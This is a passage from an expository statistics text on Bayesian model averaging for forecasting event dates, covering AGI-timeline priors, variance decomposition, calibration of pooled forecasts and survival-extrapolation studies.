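Rizopoulos and colleagues conclude that no single model would be best for every patient throughout follow-up. But between years 3.9 and 4.9, one measurement and one more year of survival changed the odds between M2 and M3 by a factor of more than 7,000. That change is suspiciously large, because the two models describe the gradient with the same kind of curve, and one uneventful year provides little evidence about which of them has the right hazard. The weights may partly reflect how they were calculated. The published formula averages the probability of the patient's record over each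 model's prior for the parameters, when it should use the posterior from the other patients. It also relies on Laplace approximations.

Their simulations are more reassuring about the forecasts themselves. They generated 200 datasets of 300 patients under each of four links between measurements and hazard, then compared predicted survival probabilities with the true ones. Averaging did about as well as using the true model, and clearly better in one of the four cases, where the true model's predictions were unstable. It did equally well when they removed the true model from the list. However, every candidate still had the right form for the measurements and the baseline hazard. The simulations also didn't include an average with fixed weights, so they don't show how much the patient-specific updating helped. *The R Package JMbayes for Fitting Joint Models* (Rizopoulos, 2014) describes software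 that includes the method.

### Updating on the absence of artificial general intelligence

A forecaster may know little except that the event has not happened. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI) from such limited evidence. He defines AGI as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort went into the field and that AGI has not arrived. He then asks what that person should believe about when AGI will arrive.

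The simplest version treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. A beta distribution describes the uncertainty about that chance. After n failed years, the probability of success in the next year is

1 / (γ + n/α)

Here 1/γ is the "first-trial probability", the chance of success in the first year. The larger α is, which Davidson calls the number of "virtual successes", the more slowly the forecast responds to failure. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) illustrates this with a first-trial probability of 1/100. After 100 failures, the chance of success on the next trial falls to 1/200 with one virtual success but only to 1/110 with ten. This model extends the two-hazard example to a continuous range of possible hazards.

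Davidson preferred first-trial probabilities between 1/1000 and 1/100, based on how often ambitious research programmes and transformative technologies had succeeded in the past. The report therefore averages over several models with different first-trial probabilities, which it calls update rules, and reweights them by the probability each gave to AGI not arriving by the end of 2020.

One of the report's examples gives equal initial weights to two rules, each with one virtual success, whose first-trial probabilities are 1/100 and 1/1000. If the first-trial probability is 1/γ, the chance of n failures in a row is (γ − 1)/(γ − 1 + n). For the 64 years without AGI to 2020, that is 99/163, or 61 percent, under the first rule and 999/1,063, or 94 percent, under the second. Updating in proportion to these chances changes the weights to 39 and 61 percent. The rules give chances of 8.9 and 1.5 percent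 for AGI by 2036, so the averaged chance is 4.4 percent, compared with 5.2 percent if the weights had stayed equal.

Davidson at first thought that updating the weights was optional, and even that fixed weights might be better. The report uses an imaginary button to show why fixed weights fail. On one theory, each press has a 50 percent chance of making a sound. On the other, the button never makes one. If the weights stay at one half, every press has a 25 percent chance of a sound, which implies a 58 percent chance of at least one sound in three presses. But the same weights give a 50 percent chance that the button can never make a sound, so the chance of hearing one can't exceed 50 percent. If the weights are updated after each silent press, the chances for the three presses are 25, 17 and 10 percent, and the chance of at least one sound is 44 percent, which is consistent with the starting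 weights. The planner would make the same error as fixed weights do if she redrew her tram model every year.

The report also considers a model in which AGI is impossible. Its survival function is always 1, so it gains weight every year that AGI does not arrive, and it gains most when the alternative gave a high probability to AGI arriving early. In the table, this model starts with a weight of 20 percent, and a single rule has the remaining 80 percent.

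| First-trial probability of the other rule | Weight on "impossible" in 2020 | AGI by 2036, with "impossible" included | AGI by 2036, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |

Raising the first-trial probability from 1/50 to 1/10 lowers the forecast. The rule with the higher probability gave only a 12 percent chance of 64 years without AGI, so after those years it loses most of its weight to the model in which AGI is never developed. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt such high first-trial probabilities.

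The size of the update also depends on when the quiet period began. Some of Davidson's rules counted growth in research effort or computing power instead of years. The weight on one optimistic rule based on research effort fell from 50 percent to 38 percent when its trials began in 1956, but only to 48 percent when they began in 2000. A year without the event provides almost no evidence about a model that gave the event almost no chance of happening that year.

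Davidson's central estimate in 2021 was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. He gave initial weights of 30 percent each to rules based on years, research effort and computing power, and 10 percent to AGI being impossible. The estimate for 2036 was 1 percent with more pessimistic inputs and 18 percent with more optimistic ones. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6 percent. Much of that fall comes from having fewer years left. For example, with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and each year counted as a trial, the chance falls from 4.2 to 2.9 percent, almost entirely because the window shrinks from 16 years to 11.

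The report deliberately ignored what AI systems could do, so these figures were never meant as a complete forecast. Davidson recommends a different method when a forecaster can measure how far a project has come toward its goal, for example by the number of transistors on a chip. The bus planner can measure this too. If the fleet were still below 900 buses after five more years, the forecast should depend on whether it had grown to 850 or stayed at 300, but a forecast that used only the absence of the event would be the same in both cases.

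## How much of the spread comes from disagreement between models

The averaged forecast for the tram line was much wider than Model A's forecast alone. The planner may want to know how much of that width comes from not knowing which model is right, because she may be able to reduce that part. Asking the city whether it might cancel the line would help her choose between the models, but it wouldn't tell her exactly when the builders will finish.

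### Splitting the variance

The usual measure of spread is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root is the standard deviation. Suppose model k has weight wₖ and gives the unknown quantity y a mean of μₖ and a variance of σₖ². The averaged forecast then has the mean μ = Σₖ wₖμₖ. The distance of y from this overall mean has two parts:

y − μ = (y − μₖ) + (μₖ − μ)

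Square both sides and average over model k's distribution for y. The first part gives σₖ². The second part is a constant, so it gives (μₖ − μ)². The cross term, 2(y − μₖ)(μₖ − μ), averages to zero because μₖ is the mean of y under model k. Averaging the result over the models gives

variance = Σₖ wₖσₖ² + Σₖ wₖ(μₖ − μ)²

The first sum is the average variance within the models, which comes from chance and parameter uncertainty. The second is the variance between the models' means, which comes from structural uncertainty. Draper calls this split a "model uncertainty audit" and points out that a forecaster who selects one model sets the second sum to zero.

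The planner can apply the formula to the number of years without a tram over the next 20, which is always finite.

| | Weight | Mean (years) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Model C | 0.2 | 17.2 | 23.1 |

The average variance within the models is 6.8 and the variance between their means is 25.3, so disagreement between the models accounts for 79 percent of the total variance. Model C has a weight of only 0.2 but contributes about three quarters of the disagreement, because its mean is almost ten years from the overall mean and the formula squares that distance. The planner should therefore start by finding out how likely the city is to cancel.

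The averaged forecast's variance is never smaller than the average of the models' variances, but it can be smaller than the largest of them. If two equally weighted models both expect an event in year 10, with variances of 1 and 9, the averaged forecast has a variance of 5. Considering more models can therefore narrow a forecast as well as widen it. Draper gives a similar warning about a reanalysis of Charles Darwin's measurements of plant heights. The original analysis assumed that the errors followed a bell curve, and the later one allowed other shapes. Allowing them can leave less uncertainty about the average difference in height, even though the analysis starts with more uncertainty about the model.

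### Dates that may be infinite

The variance is no use for the tram's opening date itself, because the line may never open and the mean date is therefore infinite.

The planner can instead split the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, such as whether the line will be open by year t. If the answer is yes with probability p, its variance is p(1 − p). Writing pₖ for model k's probability and p for the average, the same formula becomes

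p(1 − p) = Σₖ wₖpₖ(1 − pₖ) + Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − p)²

| Open by | Averaged chance | Share of variance from disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 16% | 39% |
| Year 5 | 43% | 53% |
| Year 8 | 73% | 56% |
| Year 15 | 85% | 70% |
| Ever | 86% | 65% |

In year 3, much of the uncertainty lies within Model B, which gives the line an even chance of being open by then. By year 15, the line is almost certain to be open under both Model A and Model B, so most of the uncertainty is about whether Model C is right.

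*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) shows that a similar split exists for every proper scoring rule, which is a rule that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The uncertainty in the combined forecast equals the average uncertainty in the separate forecasts plus their average divergence from the combined forecast. Squared error gives the variance version of this split, and other scoring rules can compare whole distributions.

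Krüger applied the split to US inflation forecasts that gave equal weight to a survey of professional forecasters and a statistical model. In forecasts for the current quarter, disagreement made up 7 percent of the uncertainty on average, but 47 percent in late 2008, during the financial crisis, and 52 percent in spring 2020, at the start of the pandemic. The survey was more accurate both times because its respondents had more recent information than the model.

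For inflation forecasts a year ahead, disagreement between models made up only 3 percent of the spread on average, although inflation is harder to predict that far in advance. A small share shows that the models agree, but they may all be wrong in the same way. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) observe in *Forecast combinations* that the forecasts people combine usually rely on overlapping information and similar methods.

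A single percentage also doesn't show which models disagree or in which direction. Draper recommends that readers at least see each model's forecast and posterior probability, so they can judge whether the combined result is sensible. For an event time, this means showing each model's probability that the event will happen by each year, and that it will never happen, next to the averaged probabilities.

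### Oil prices: three sources of spread

Draper's oil price forecast has three sources of uncertainty: the scenario, the economic model and the error around each model's forecast. The range of $27 to $51 a barrel for 1986 reflected only the disagreement between models under the middle, or "reference", scenario. Draper added the other scenarios and an allowance for forecast error. The Stanford group had not estimated that error, so he assumed a standard deviation of 25 percent of each forecast.

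The combined distribution had a mean of $46, a standard deviation of about $30, and a 90 percent range of $20 to $92. Under the reference scenario, the standard deviation between the models was $8. Draper split the variance three ways by applying the formula twice, first between scenarios and then between models within each scenario.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between scenarios | 354 | 40% |
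| Differences between models within a scenario | 363 | 41% |
| Forecast error within a model and scenario | 178 | 20% |
| Total | 895 | |

Draper chose the weights behind these figures by judgement and did not update them on data, so they are not posterior model probabilities. The split describes the uncertainty implied by his judgements.

Most of the variance comes from two scenarios in which OPEC, an organisation of oil-exporting countries, suddenly lost production capacity. Draper gave each a probability of 4 percent, but their average forecasts were $82 and $121. Applying the formula to his published figures shows that the two scenarios account for 78 percent of the variance between scenarios and 71 percent of the variance between models.

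Both scenarios predicted very high prices, but the actual price fell to about $13. The variance combines spread above and below the mean, so its large increase exaggerates how much better the combined forecast allowed for a fall. The lower limit moved only from $27 to $20. The combined forecast still did not rule out $13, where its density was about one eighteenth of its peak. Someone investing on the assumption that oil would stay expensive needed to know the chance of a low price, which can't be calculated from the variance alone.

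### *Challenger*: agreement within the data and disagreement outside it

In the *Challenger* analysis, Draper estimated the chance that a booster joint's rubber seal would erode at 31°F by averaging six model structures, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The data were 138 yes-or-no observations, one for each of the six joints on 23 earlier flights. Draper calculated the posterior probabilities with a large-sample approximation closely related to the BIC.

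The logit, probit and complementary log-log are S-shaped curves that convert temperature into a probability. One model also included the pressure at which engineers tested the joints for leaks, and another included the square of the temperature.

| Structure | Posterior probability | Mean chance of erosion at 31°F | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log, temperature | 0.282 | 0.97 | 0.009 |
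| Logit, temperature | 0.286 | 0.90 | 0.0227 |
| Probit, temperature | 0.300 | 0.85 | 0.0327 |
| Logit, temperature and pressure | 0.064 | 0.88 | 0.0307 |
| Logit, temperature and its square | 0.063 | 0.54 | 0.204 |
| No temperature effect | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |
| Average | | 0.88 | 0.0473 |

The first five curves nearly coincide over the temperatures of the earlier flights, so the good fit of any one was no evidence that the others would give the same prediction at 31°F.

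The variance of the averaged forecast is 0.0473, of which 0.0338 comes from uncertainty within the structures and 0.0135 from disagreement between them. The total is more than twice the variance of the logit-temperature model, which an earlier published analysis had selected. Disagreement explains about half of that increase, and the rest arises because the other structures have larger variances, on average, than the logit-temperature model. The earlier analysis gave a 90 percent interval of 0.5 to 1 for the chance of erosion, and Draper's average gave 0.33 to 1.

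In Draper's table, the model with squared temperature has a variance of 0.204, more than four times that of the model average. This contradicts his remark that the overall uncertainty in his examples exceeded that of any single model. The squared-temperature model has a posterior probability of only 6 percent but supplies 43 percent of the averaged variance. Without it, and with the other weights rescaled, the total variance would have been about 0.028, not much above the logit-temperature model's 0.0227.

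That model's squared term allows the risk to fall again at very low temperatures, but Draper cites strong engineering reasons to expect the risk to keep rising as rubber gets colder. Someone who trusted those reasons would give the model a lower prior probability and get a narrower forecast.

Adding more model structures would not widen the forecast without limit. Draper cites an analysis that assumed little more than independent failures and a risk that rises as temperature falls, but still bounded the chance of erosion between 0.33 and 1. The extra uncertainty did not change the practical conclusion, because erosion was likely at 31°F under both the selected model and the model average.

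### When the averaged forecast is too wide

Averaging can also produce forecasts that are too uncertain. Suppose an event happens half the time, and two forecasters each see a different clue about it. Each clue is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the other, so each forecaster gives a calibrated forecast of either 80 or 20 percent. When both forecast 80 percent, their average is also 80 percent. But the two clues together give odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, so the event happens in 94 percent of these cases.

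Ranjan and Gneiting showed in *Combining probability forecasts* (2010) that any weighted average of different, calibrated forecasts of a yes-or-no event is uncalibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan extended the result to forecasts of numerical quantities in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) and showed that the average is too spread out.

The proof uses the probability that each forecast gave to values no higher than the actual outcome. If a model's forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many forecasts, with a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. The averaged forecast gives the weighted average of its members' probabilities, which has a smaller variance unless those probabilities are perfectly correlated. Outcomes therefore fall near the middle of the averaged forecast too often, so it is too wide.

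Krüger calculates that if each member's stated variance matches its average squared error, the averaged forecast's stated variance exceeds its average squared error by twice the disagreement. This is because disagreement raises the stated variance above the members' average and lowers the squared error below their average by the same amount. In one example, three forecasters each know a different part of a random total, and each has an average stated variance of 3.5, which matches their average squared error. Combining their forecasts with equal weights lowers the average squared error to 2.83 but raises the average stated variance to 4.17.

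This result applies when the weights are fixed and each model is individually calibrated, but posterior model probabilities assume that one candidate is correct. Suppose one model gives an event an 80 percent chance, a rival gives it 20 percent, and each is the correct model in half of many similar cases. The averaged forecast is 50 percent, and the event happens half the time. The average is therefore calibrated, although neither model is, since events given 80 percent by the first model and 20 percent by the second happen half the time. If both models had given 80 percent, the correct forecast would have been 80 percent, not the 94 percent obtained by treating the two forecasts as independent evidence and starting from even odds.

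The planner therefore has to decide whether her candidates are rival explanations or each describe part of the same process. The tram models are rivals, because the city either will or won't cancel. But suppose one bus model used manufacturers' order books and another used city budgets, and both had been calibrated in other regions. Both could be informative at once, and averaging them by posterior probability would usually make the forecast too wide. The extra width would be small if the models agreed or if one had nearly all the weight.

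Where the data allow it, the best remedy is to build a single model that uses both sources. Gneiting and Ranjan compared this with averaging two models of daily S&P 500 returns. One model described changes in volatility and the other dependence on the previous day. On later data, the weighted average had a mean log score of 3.469, and the single model with both features scored 3.473.

### Correcting the excess spread

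When the forecaster can't combine the information, she can recalibrate the averaged forecast, adjusting it so that its stated probabilities match past outcomes. Gneiting and Ranjan study two ways of doing this. The spread-adjusted pool multiplies each member's distances from its own median by a factor c before averaging, so a c below 1 narrows every member. For each value, the beta-transformed pool averages the members' probabilities that the outcome will be no higher than that value, then passes the average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. The forecast doesn't change if both beta parameters are 1. Setting both to 1.5 narrows it, turning a probability of 10 percent into 5 percent and 90 percent into 95.

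They tested both on two-day forecasts of the maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport. They took a single temperature from each of eight versions of a weather model, corrected it for bias, and turned it into a bell curve with a spread based on past errors. They used 500 days to fit the weights and corrections, and another 559 to test them.

| Forecast | Typical standard deviation (°C) | Variance of the outcome probabilities (ideal 0.083) | Mean log score |
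|---|---|---|---|
| Best single member by log score | 2.00 | 0.069 | −2.041 |
| Plain weighted average | 2.15 | 0.057 | −2.010 |
| Spread-adjusted, c = 0.77 | 1.79 | 0.070 | −1.961 |
| Beta-transformed, both parameters 1.47 | 1.77 | 0.072 | −1.960 |

The plain average scored better than every member model even though its forecast was too wide. Both corrections improved it further, but neither removed all the excess width, partly because the members' own forecasts were slightly too wide in the test period.

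Weather forecasters also use Bayesian model averaging, which fits the weights and a common spread at the same time. It scored −1.963, almost the same as the two corrections, because the joint fit gave a spread of 1.57°C instead of the members' separate values of 1.96 to 2.21°C. Its weights are those that best fit past forecasts, so they are not posterior model probabilities in the sense used here.

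Narrowing an averaged forecast that is not too wide would make it overconfident. Forecasts from single models are often too narrow, and the extra spread from averaging may correct this. Krüger's combined exchange-rate forecasts were significantly too wide for two of four currencies, while his combined inflation forecasts showed no significant error in either direction. Checking whether a correction is needed requires comparing past forecasts with outcomes. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that the plain average may be the better choice when the record of past forecasts is short.

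A forecaster of a single date rarely has such a record, and borrowing a correction from another field is risky. If the planner applied a beta transformation with both parameters at 1.5 to the tram forecast, the chance of never opening would fall from 14 percent to 9 percent, although she had learned nothing about the city's plans. The spread adjustment would not work for Model C, because its median is "never". She could estimate a correction for the bus forecast by making the same kind of forecast for many regions whose fleets have already passed 900 or stopped growing. If the actual dates fell near the middle of those forecasts too often, she would have reason to narrow her own.

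## Averaging compared with choosing the single best model

Averaging takes more work than forecasting from the most probable model alone, and the result is harder to explain. The extra work is worthwhile only if it produces better forecasts. Two mathematical results, both about the log score, are relevant to whether it does, and researchers have also run tests on real and simulated data.

### The expected log score

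In 1994 David Madigan and Adrian Raftery showed that an averaged forecast has a better expected log score than any single candidate, a result that Fragoso and Louzada Neto cite in favour of the method. The proof is short. Write p̄(y) for the probability that the averaged forecast gives to an outcome y, and pⱼ(y) for the probability that model j gives it. If p̄ describes how the outcome will really arise, the expected advantage of averaging is

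Σ p̄(y) log p̄(y) − Σ p̄(y) log pⱼ(y) = −Σ p̄(y) log[pⱼ(y)/p̄(y)]

where each sum runs over all the possible outcomes. The logarithm of a positive number x is never more than x − 1. Putting pⱼ(y)/p̄(y) in place of x gives

Σ p̄(y) log[pⱼ(y)/p̄(y)] ≤ Σ p̄(y) [pⱼ(y)/p̄(y) − 1] = Σ pⱼ(y) − Σ p̄(y) = 1 − 1 = 0

The advantage therefore cannot be negative, and it is zero only if model j and the average assign the same probability to every outcome. For dates, integrals replace the sums.

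The proof is weak because its first step calculates the expectation under p̄, the averaged distribution itself. The same inequality holds for any two distributions, whether or not one is an average, so every forecaster expects her own beliefs to get the best log score. A planner who believed only in Model A of the tram line could use the inequality to prove that Model A beats the average.

The averaged forecast gives a 43 percent chance that the tram line opens within five years, and Model A gives 27 percent. The table shows each forecast's expected log score for three possible values of the true chance.

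| True chance of opening within 5 years | Averaged forecast (43%) | Model A alone (27%) |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | −0.68 | −0.74 |
| 27% | −0.64 | −0.58 |
| 10% | −0.59 | −0.41 |

Averaging has the better expected score only if the true chance is above about 35 percent. In the last row, neither forecast is right, but Model A's is closer.

The result is useful to the planner if she trusts her weights. Suppose she forecasts many similar projects, and Model A is right in 50 percent of them, Model B in 30 percent and Model C in 20 percent. Averaging then gains about 0.06 per forecast over always using Model A. But the weights may not match such frequencies, and none of the candidates may be right. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, call model averaging flawed when none of the candidates is the process that produced the data.

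### A guarantee for any sequence of data

The other result needs no assumption about how the data arise. Suppose a forecaster predicts a series of observations one at a time and updates her model weights by Bayes' theorem after each. As with the marginal likelihood of a single model, multiplying her forecasts together gives the probability of the whole series:

p̄(y₁, …, yₙ) = Σₖ p(Mₖ) × p(y₁, …, yₙ | Mₖ) ≥ p(Mⱼ) × p(y₁, …, yₙ | Mⱼ)

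The inequality holds because no term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. Taking logarithms gives

total log score of the average ≥ total log score of model j − log(1/p(Mⱼ))

With four equally weighted models, the averaged forecast's total log score falls short of the best model's by at most log 4, or 1.39. This limit does not depend on the number of observations. It holds even if every candidate model is wrong, or if an opponent chooses the data to make the forecast score badly. The limit grows slowly as the number of models increases. With equal weights, it is 3.0 for 20 models and 10.4 for the 32,768 models of the liver disease trial.

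The discussion of marginal likelihoods used two models of ten yes-or-no outcomes, one that fixed the chance of a yes at 1/2 and one that treated it as unknown. When these models have equal prior weights, the limit is log 2, or about 0.69.

| Outcomes | Chance fixed at 1/2 | Unknown chance | Average | Shortfall from the better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten yeses | −6.93 | −2.40 | −3.08 | 0.68 |
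| Five yeses and five noes, alternating | −6.93 | −7.93 | −7.31 | 0.38 |

A forecaster who committed to the fixed chance at the start would have lost 4.5 on the ten yeses.

Choosing the model with the best record before each observation has no such limit. Suppose one model always gives a 90 percent chance of a yes and another always gives 10 percent. The forecaster uses the first model when their records are tied, and the outcomes alternate, starting with a no. The first no puts the second model ahead, so she switches to it, and the yes that follows ties the records again. The model she is using therefore gives every outcome a probability of 10 percent. After ten outcomes her total is −23.0, while each model and their average have −12.0, and her shortfall keeps growing as the series continues. Few real series are this unfavorable, but a forecaster who switches between two closely matched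 models can lose something in the same way.

For the bus fleet, averaging limits the loss from choosing the wrong model. With a weight of 0.6 on the exponential model and 0.4 on the other, the averaged chance that the fleet never reaches 900 buses was 6 percent. Suppose the exponential model alone gives that outcome a chance of one in 10,000. If the fleet stops growing at 850, a planner who selected the exponential model gets a log score of −9.2, compared with −2.8 for the average. If the exponential model is right, her score beats the average's by at most log(1/0.6), or about 0.5.

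The guarantee applies to the total score, so it offers less protection on a long extrapolation than it seems to. If we treat the event date as the last observation in the series, the average can score as much as log(1/wⱼ) worse than model j on that observation, where wⱼ is the model's weight when the planner makes the forecast. Suppose four models start with equal weights and the earlier data reduce one model's weight to 0.002. If that model is right about the date, the average may score 6.2 worse on it. The total shortfall is still only 1.39, because the average scored 4.8 better than this model on the earlier data, but that lead doesn't help a planner who needs only the date.

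The average can meet the guarantee and still be a bad forecast. If every candidate puts the event ten years too early, the average will too. The log score also does not measure error in years. A shortfall of 1.39 means that the average gave the actual date a quarter of the probability density that the best model gave it, but the average's median could be wrong by one year or by fifteen.

### Tests on held-out data

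In their 1999 tutorial, Hoeting, Madigan, Raftery and Volinsky tested averaging on the liver disease trial. They randomly split the patients into two halves, fitted the models to one half and predicted the other, which had 152 patients and 61 deaths. Sroka and colleagues reproduce the results.

All the candidates were Cox models, which estimate how each patient's characteristics multiply the hazard but leave its course over time unspecified. A model of this kind can't give the probability of a death on a particular date without further estimates. What it does give, whenever a death occurs, is the probability that the person who dies is this patient and not one of the others still under observation:

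exp(xβ) / (sum of exp(xβ) over everyone still under observation)

x stands for a patient's characteristics and β for their estimated effects. The partial predictive score is the sum of the logarithms of this probability over all deaths, with the sign reversed, so lower scores are better. For the averaged forecast, the probability is a weighted average over the models.

The tutorial also sorted the held-out patients into three groups by predicted risk. The table shows how many patients each method put in each group and what share of them died.

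| Method | Partial predictive score | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 217.1 | 8% of 37 | 24% of 62 | 81% of 53 |
| Stepwise selection | 220.7 | 7% of 44 | 29% of 51 | 75% of 57 |
| Most probable model | 221.6 | 9% of 46 | 26% of 42 | 72% of 64 |

Stepwise selection chose the most probable model when given the full data, but not when given half of it. Averaging beat the stepwise model by 3.6 over 61 deaths, which means that at each death it gave the patient who died about 6 percent more probability on average. It gave about 8 percent more than the most probable model did.

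In a published reply, Draper said the tutorial was "stretching a bit" in its reading of the risk groups. He added standard errors to the death rates, giving 81 ± 5, 75 ± 6 and 72 ± 6 percent for the high-risk groups. With the low- and medium-risk groups combined, the rates were 18, 19 and 17 percent, each ± 4. He called this "hardly a rousing victory" for averaging. He thought that repeating the random split many times would probably produce a statistically significant difference, but not one that mattered much in practice.

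The counts support him. Averaging and stepwise selection each put 43 of the patients who died in the high-risk group. The gap between 81 and 75 percent arises because averaging put 10 survivors in that group and stepwise selection put 14. The most probable model put 46 of the patients who died in its high-risk group, but also more survivors than averaging did. All three methods sorted the same patients, so the separate standard errors probably overstate the uncertainty about the differences between the methods, but a difference of four survivors is still very small.

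Raftery, Madigan and Volinsky (1996), in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Survival Analysis Improves Predictive Performance*, were more positive. They had used the same trial as one of two examples and judged the improvement large enough that it "could be clinically useful". In 1997, with Richard Kronmal, they studied the risk of stroke among participants in the Cardiovascular Health Study, and averaging again predicted better than standard selection. The stroke study averaged over only some of the possible models. According to Sroka and colleagues, it used a search algorithm to find the best models and then discarded those with poor BIC values.

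Selection also made individual predictors look more certain than they were. In the liver trial, urine copper had a p-value of 0.009 in the stepwise model, which most researchers would count as strong evidence. But a doctor who saw only that model would not know that the models including urine copper had only 72 percent of the posterior probability.

The tutorial's other example tested whether the forecasts were too narrow. It used records of 251 men to predict body fat from 13 measurements, such as weight, height and wrist size. The measurements allow 2¹³, or 8,192, regression models. The most probable model had only 14 percent of the posterior probability. In R-bloggers' *Replicating the Body Fat Example*, which uses a slightly different prior for the parameters, the most probable model has 20 percent. Three standard selection methods all chose the same eight-measurement model.

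The test was how many held-out men fell inside each method's 90 percent prediction intervals. Draper also tested a single regression that used all 13 measurements. Its intervals contained 86.4 percent of the held-out men, with a standard error of 3.3 points. This was closer to 90 percent than any selected model came, but no better than averaging. The selected models' intervals were somewhat too narrow, as theory predicts, while the full regression fell short by only about one standard error.

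The intervals from Draper's regression contained 95 percent of the men used to fit it and far fewer of the others. He then generated a dataset ten times as large with the same averages and correlations, and the intervals contained 90.6 percent of the data used in fitting and 89.2 percent of the rest. With enough observations for each predictor, a single model that included every predictor was very well calibrated.

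A forecaster of dates often has no equivalent of the full regression, because exponential and levelling-off growth are different shapes rather than optional terms in a single model. The closest substitute is one flexible family, such as the hazard curve in survextrap. These tests also provide little evidence about long extrapolations, because the held-out people came from the same groups and were observed over the same range as the people used to fit the models.

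### Tests on extrapolated survival

Forecasts of lifetime survival from short trials resemble the bus planner's problem more closely. *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival* warns that standard survival curves are more likely to disagree about the long term when trial data are less complete, and advises checking the curves against disease registries, other trials and clinical opinion.

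Choosing a curve also determines how uncertain the forecast looks. In *How Uncertain is the Survival Extrapolation?*, Kearns and colleagues (2020) fitted seven common survival models to four hypothetical datasets. Beyond the period covered by the data, uncertainty about the hazard could grow, shrink or stay the same, depending on the model. For example, an exponential model has a single constant hazard, so its uncertainty about the hazard is the same in year 30 as in year 3. They recommend asking whether a model's uncertainty is clinically plausible before choosing it. They did not test averaging, but their result shows why an interval from one selected model is a poor guide to how wrong the extrapolation could be.

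*Bayesian Solutions for Handling Uncertainty in Survival Extrapolation* (Negrín et al., 2017) compared averaging with choosing a single model on a case where the later data were available. An earlier study had used eight years of registry data to compare two artificial hips, the Charnley and the Spectron. Negrín and colleagues fitted a wide range of distributions to the time until a patient needed a replacement, and added an optimistic and a sceptical model in case the parameters changed over time. All the models gave similar results for the first eight years and different ones afterwards.

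| Analysis | Probability that the Spectron was cost-effective |
|---|---|
| Best-fitting model, 8 years of data | 100% |
| Averaged models, 8 years of data | 93% |
| 16 years of data | 0% |

Averaging moved the forecast in the right direction and left some probability for the conclusion that the longer follow-up supported. But a health service would almost certainly have made the same wrong decision at a probability of 93 percent as at 100 percent. The Spectron's later failures followed a pattern that had hardly begun to show by year eight, so the models that predicted it received little weight.

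One case can't show how often averaging helps. In their 2020 study, *Extrapolating Parametric Survival Models in Health Technology Assessment*, Gallacher, Kimani and Stallard simulated datasets with known true survival, imitating the recruitment and follow-up of real trials. They fitted eight standard curves to each dataset and chose among them by log-likelihood, BIC or the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which resembles BIC but penalizes extra parameters less in all but tiny samples. The criteria often selected different curves, and typical follow-up was too short for reliable extrapolation. When follow-up was longer, choosing by BIC gave the most accurate estimates.

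In *Extrapolating Parametric Survival Models in Health Technology Assessment Using Model Averaging* (2021), the same three researchers applied averaging to these simulations, with 10,000 datasets for each of 12 scenarios. They estimated restricted mean survival time, the average number of years survived up to a fixed horizon. One average weighted the curves by BIC, and the other gave equal weight to every curve whose AIC or BIC was within a set distance of the best.

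Averaging was more accurate than selection in most scenarios, except some in which the true curve was exponential and BIC already chose it. Removing curves with implausible extrapolations reduced the error of every method. In most scenarios, the equal-weight average with a wide cut-off beat the BIC-weighted average. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from including several reasonable curves, and less from weighting them by their fit to the trial.

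Bartoš, Aust and Haaf (2022), in *Informed Bayesian Survival Analysis*, found less benefit from averaging. They based their simulations on a colon cancer trial, with five families of survival curve, four sizes of treatment effect and samples of 50, 200 or 1,000 patients. They simulated 500 datasets for each of the 60 combinations. Follow-up stopped at five years, and the methods had to predict average survival at 20 years. To make the test realistic, they dropped the data-generating family from the list of candidates.

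In simulations by Bartoš and colleagues with 50 or 200 patients, averaging predicted survival more accurately than choosing one family by Bayes factor. But choosing by AIC or BIC did about as well as averaging and gave less biased estimates. With 1,000 patients, all the methods gave similar results. Bartoš and colleagues conclude that averaging had no clear advantage for predicting survival, but warn that this may be because they based the simulations on a single trial.

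The AIC and BIC versions also estimated parameters by maximum likelihood, while the averaged models used priors from earlier colon cancer trials. The fairest test of averaging itself is therefore the comparison with selection by Bayes factor, which used the same priors. In that comparison, averaging helped in the smaller samples.

Both simulation studies judged the survival forecasts mainly by the accuracy of a single estimate. Neither shows whether 90 percent intervals for long-term survival contain the true value 90 percent of the time, and averaging should improve these intervals most. An averaged estimate can be as far from the truth as the selected model's estimate and still have a range that better reflects the uncertainty.

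In *The use of registry data to extrapolate overall survival results*, Martina, Abrams and colleagues (2019) extended survival curves from a trial of 502 patients with advanced melanoma, followed for 48 months, to 80 months. Of the methods they tried, averaging gave the lowest variability for the area under the curve up to month 72, and they recommend it as a viable approach when long-term data are missing. This result is hard to interpret. A mixture can't have a lower variance than all its members, so the low figure suggests that the averaged models differed from the ones fitted separately, or that the calculation left out some of the disagreement between them. Low variability also doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate, and they checked plausibility mainly by eye against published registry figures.

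Averaging remains rare in this field. Bartoš and colleagues cite a review of 14 recent appraisals of medical treatments that extrapolated survival, and none of the appraisals used averaging.

### When selection does as well

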